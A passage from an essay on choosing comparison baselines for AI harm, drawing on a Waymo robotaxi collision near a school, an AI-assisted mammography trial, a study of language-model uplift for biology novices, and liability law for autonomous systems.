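The claim about reactions may well be true, but "this same situation" includes a car already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed to brake in a panic. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before it.

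A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Braking equally hard over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts at. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square of its speed would have been 225, so it would have stopped before reaching her. The attentive human in Waymo's model reacts later and slows only from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. That would still stop a car travelling at 9 mph, since 9² = 81.

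| Driver | Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, by Waymo's model | 17 mph | about 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, driving slower | 15 mph | no impact |
| Attentive human, driving slower | 9 mph | no impact |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that the girl would have run out in the same way and the cars would have braked equally hard. They don't prove that the car should have been going slower. But Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears, and one that starts when the car nears the school could lead to the opposite conclusion.

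Waymo's post doesn't name the model it used. The company's established model of an attentive driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used it in simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 dangerous situations that other road users started, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON copies whatever the automated system did before the danger arose. The comparison can therefore test how well the system reacts, but not whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

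In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, developed with TU Delft, that can also represent a driver who anticipates risks. Running it on the Santa Monica collision would answer Koopman more directly. Someone would still have to decide how cautious a competent driver is outside a school, and it would be better if the company under investigation did not decide this alone.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating the broader question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, a parent who campaigns for safer streets compares Waymo's cars with the speeding and distracted drivers who already endanger children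 there. She and Koopman can both be right, because she is comparing the cars with typical drivers rather than the good drivers he has in mind.

Comparing the robotaxi with the particular driver it replaced gives another answer, that the robotaxi harmed the girl. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger. If that passenger had taken an ordinary taxi, the driver would probably have reached the spot a few seconds earlier or later, or gone another way, and not hit her. But nearly every traffic accident depends on timing in this way, so the comparison would also count against a perfect driver.

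### Trials with and without AI

In medicine, researchers can choose the comparison before a study starts. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, without more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

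This is good evidence for radiologists using AI, but it doesn't show how AI would do alone. The human baseline is also demanding. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same AI support might bring a larger gain there. The 67 measure detection rather than harm prevented, since finding a cancer earlier doesn't always help the patient. Some cancers would never have caused trouble.

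In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) needed a different baseline because they were concerned that language models might help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025, and found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

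Comparing the models with human experts would have been misleading here, because misuse should be judged by how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than without it. Some models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but that adds little danger if novices can't turn the advice into working experiments. Conversely, a model that gives worse advice than a professional biologist could still be dangerous, because most novices have no biologist to ask.

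### Different victims

Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries thanks to its cars. The company subtracted its injury crashes, about 182, from the roughly 1,023 that the benchmark predicts and assumed at least one injured person per crash, so there is no way to identify the 841 people.

The figure is also a net one. Assuming one victim per crash, the cars may have spared 841 people and injured 182 who would have been hurt anyway, or spared 1,023 and injured 182 who would otherwise have been fine. Crash rates can't show which happened, just as a drug trial can't show how many patients a treatment killed who would have lived without it.

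A defender of the cars can reply that people don't know in advance which group they will be in. If the cars reduce everyone's risk, everyone has reason to welcome them beforehand, including the people they later injure. Waymo's figures support this reply for several kinds of road user, with 93% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, 86% fewer for cyclists and 82% fewer for motorcyclists.

The reply fails for any group whose risk goes up, and a good average can hide that increase. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a new federal inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the company had installed a software fix. Waymo's recall filing reported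 no collisions. Even so, these cars could be more dangerous than ordinary drivers to children getting off a bus, while being less dangerous to pedestrians in general. Under the British draft principles, the government should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

Even if no group is at greater risk, a good average doesn't defeat one person's claim. A surgeon who saves more patients than any colleague is still liable for carelessly leaving a sponge inside one of them. The family of the patient with the missed tumour can make the same argument about the AI system. But the comparison is only partly fair to the hospital. The surgeon could have removed the sponge without saving fewer patients, whereas the hospital may have been unable to get the 120 extra diagnoses without the 50 extra misses.

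If so, the hospital may have harmed the patient without being negligent. One solution is to compensate victims without asking how a human would have performed. Britain already does this for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must pay for an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself, whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Negligence by a machine

Courts usually judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and several proposals would apply this test to machines. William Widen and Koopman suggest treating the "computer driver" as owing the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer liable for any breach. A jury could then judge the Santa Monica collision much as if a person had been driving, without having to analyse the software, and Waymo could not use its crash rate elsewhere as a defence.

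Manufacturers are often liable for defective products even if they took care. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposes that suppliers who can show that their system is safer than a reasonable person should instead be liable only for negligence. This would reward companies for replacing dangerous human drivers, but someone injured by such a system could find it harder to get compensation than someone injured by a faulty toaster.

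The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, keeps liability without fault and extends it to software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect", which leaves courts to choose between average and careful human performance. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, which limits comparison with the best system. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in cases about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

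In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers over unsafe designs. A central question would be whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. This test compares an AI system with a safer version of itself instead of with a human, so a robotaxi could fail it even if it drove better than any human driver.

### When AI becomes the usual way

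Abbott also thinks that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, they should set the standard for humans. A driver who hit a child could then be liable because a computer would have stopped in time, even if no human could have. This seems harsh on a driver who did everything a person could, but the driver could have let the car drive. That defence of the rule is less convincing if only rich people can afford such cars.

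Courts have already treated the failure to use a new technology as negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

That reasoning helps with a puzzle about mammograms. If AI support finds 67 more cancers in every 1,000, does a hospital that doesn't use it harm those patients? On a normal-course baseline, it doesn't while most hospitals work without AI, but it does once most have adopted it. Yet a woman whose cancer the hospital misses loses just as much in either case. The hospital's duty to her can change, but that should depend more on how good the evidence is and whether the hospital can afford the system than on how many others have bought it.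 On an inaction baseline, the hospital never harms her by not using AI, though it might wrong her.

AI can also make the human baseline worse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they began using it. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the drop. If doctors lose skill in this way, a hospital that compares AI with its doctors' present unaided work will overestimate the benefit of AI. The hospital should compare AI with how well its doctors did before they began using it, or how well they would do with regular unaided practice.

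A moving baseline can hide a growing risk of misuse. Suppose a developer withholds any model that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by more than 5 percentage points, and each new model raises it by 2. If the developer compares each model with the one before, it will release all of them, and after ten models the success rate will have risen by 20 points. If it instead used novices without AI help as the baseline, as Hong and colleagues did, it would withhold the third model, because the success rate would be 6 points above that baseline. Withholding the third model may prevent little harm when people already have the second, but the same reasoning applies to each later release, so the developer also needs to track the total increase.
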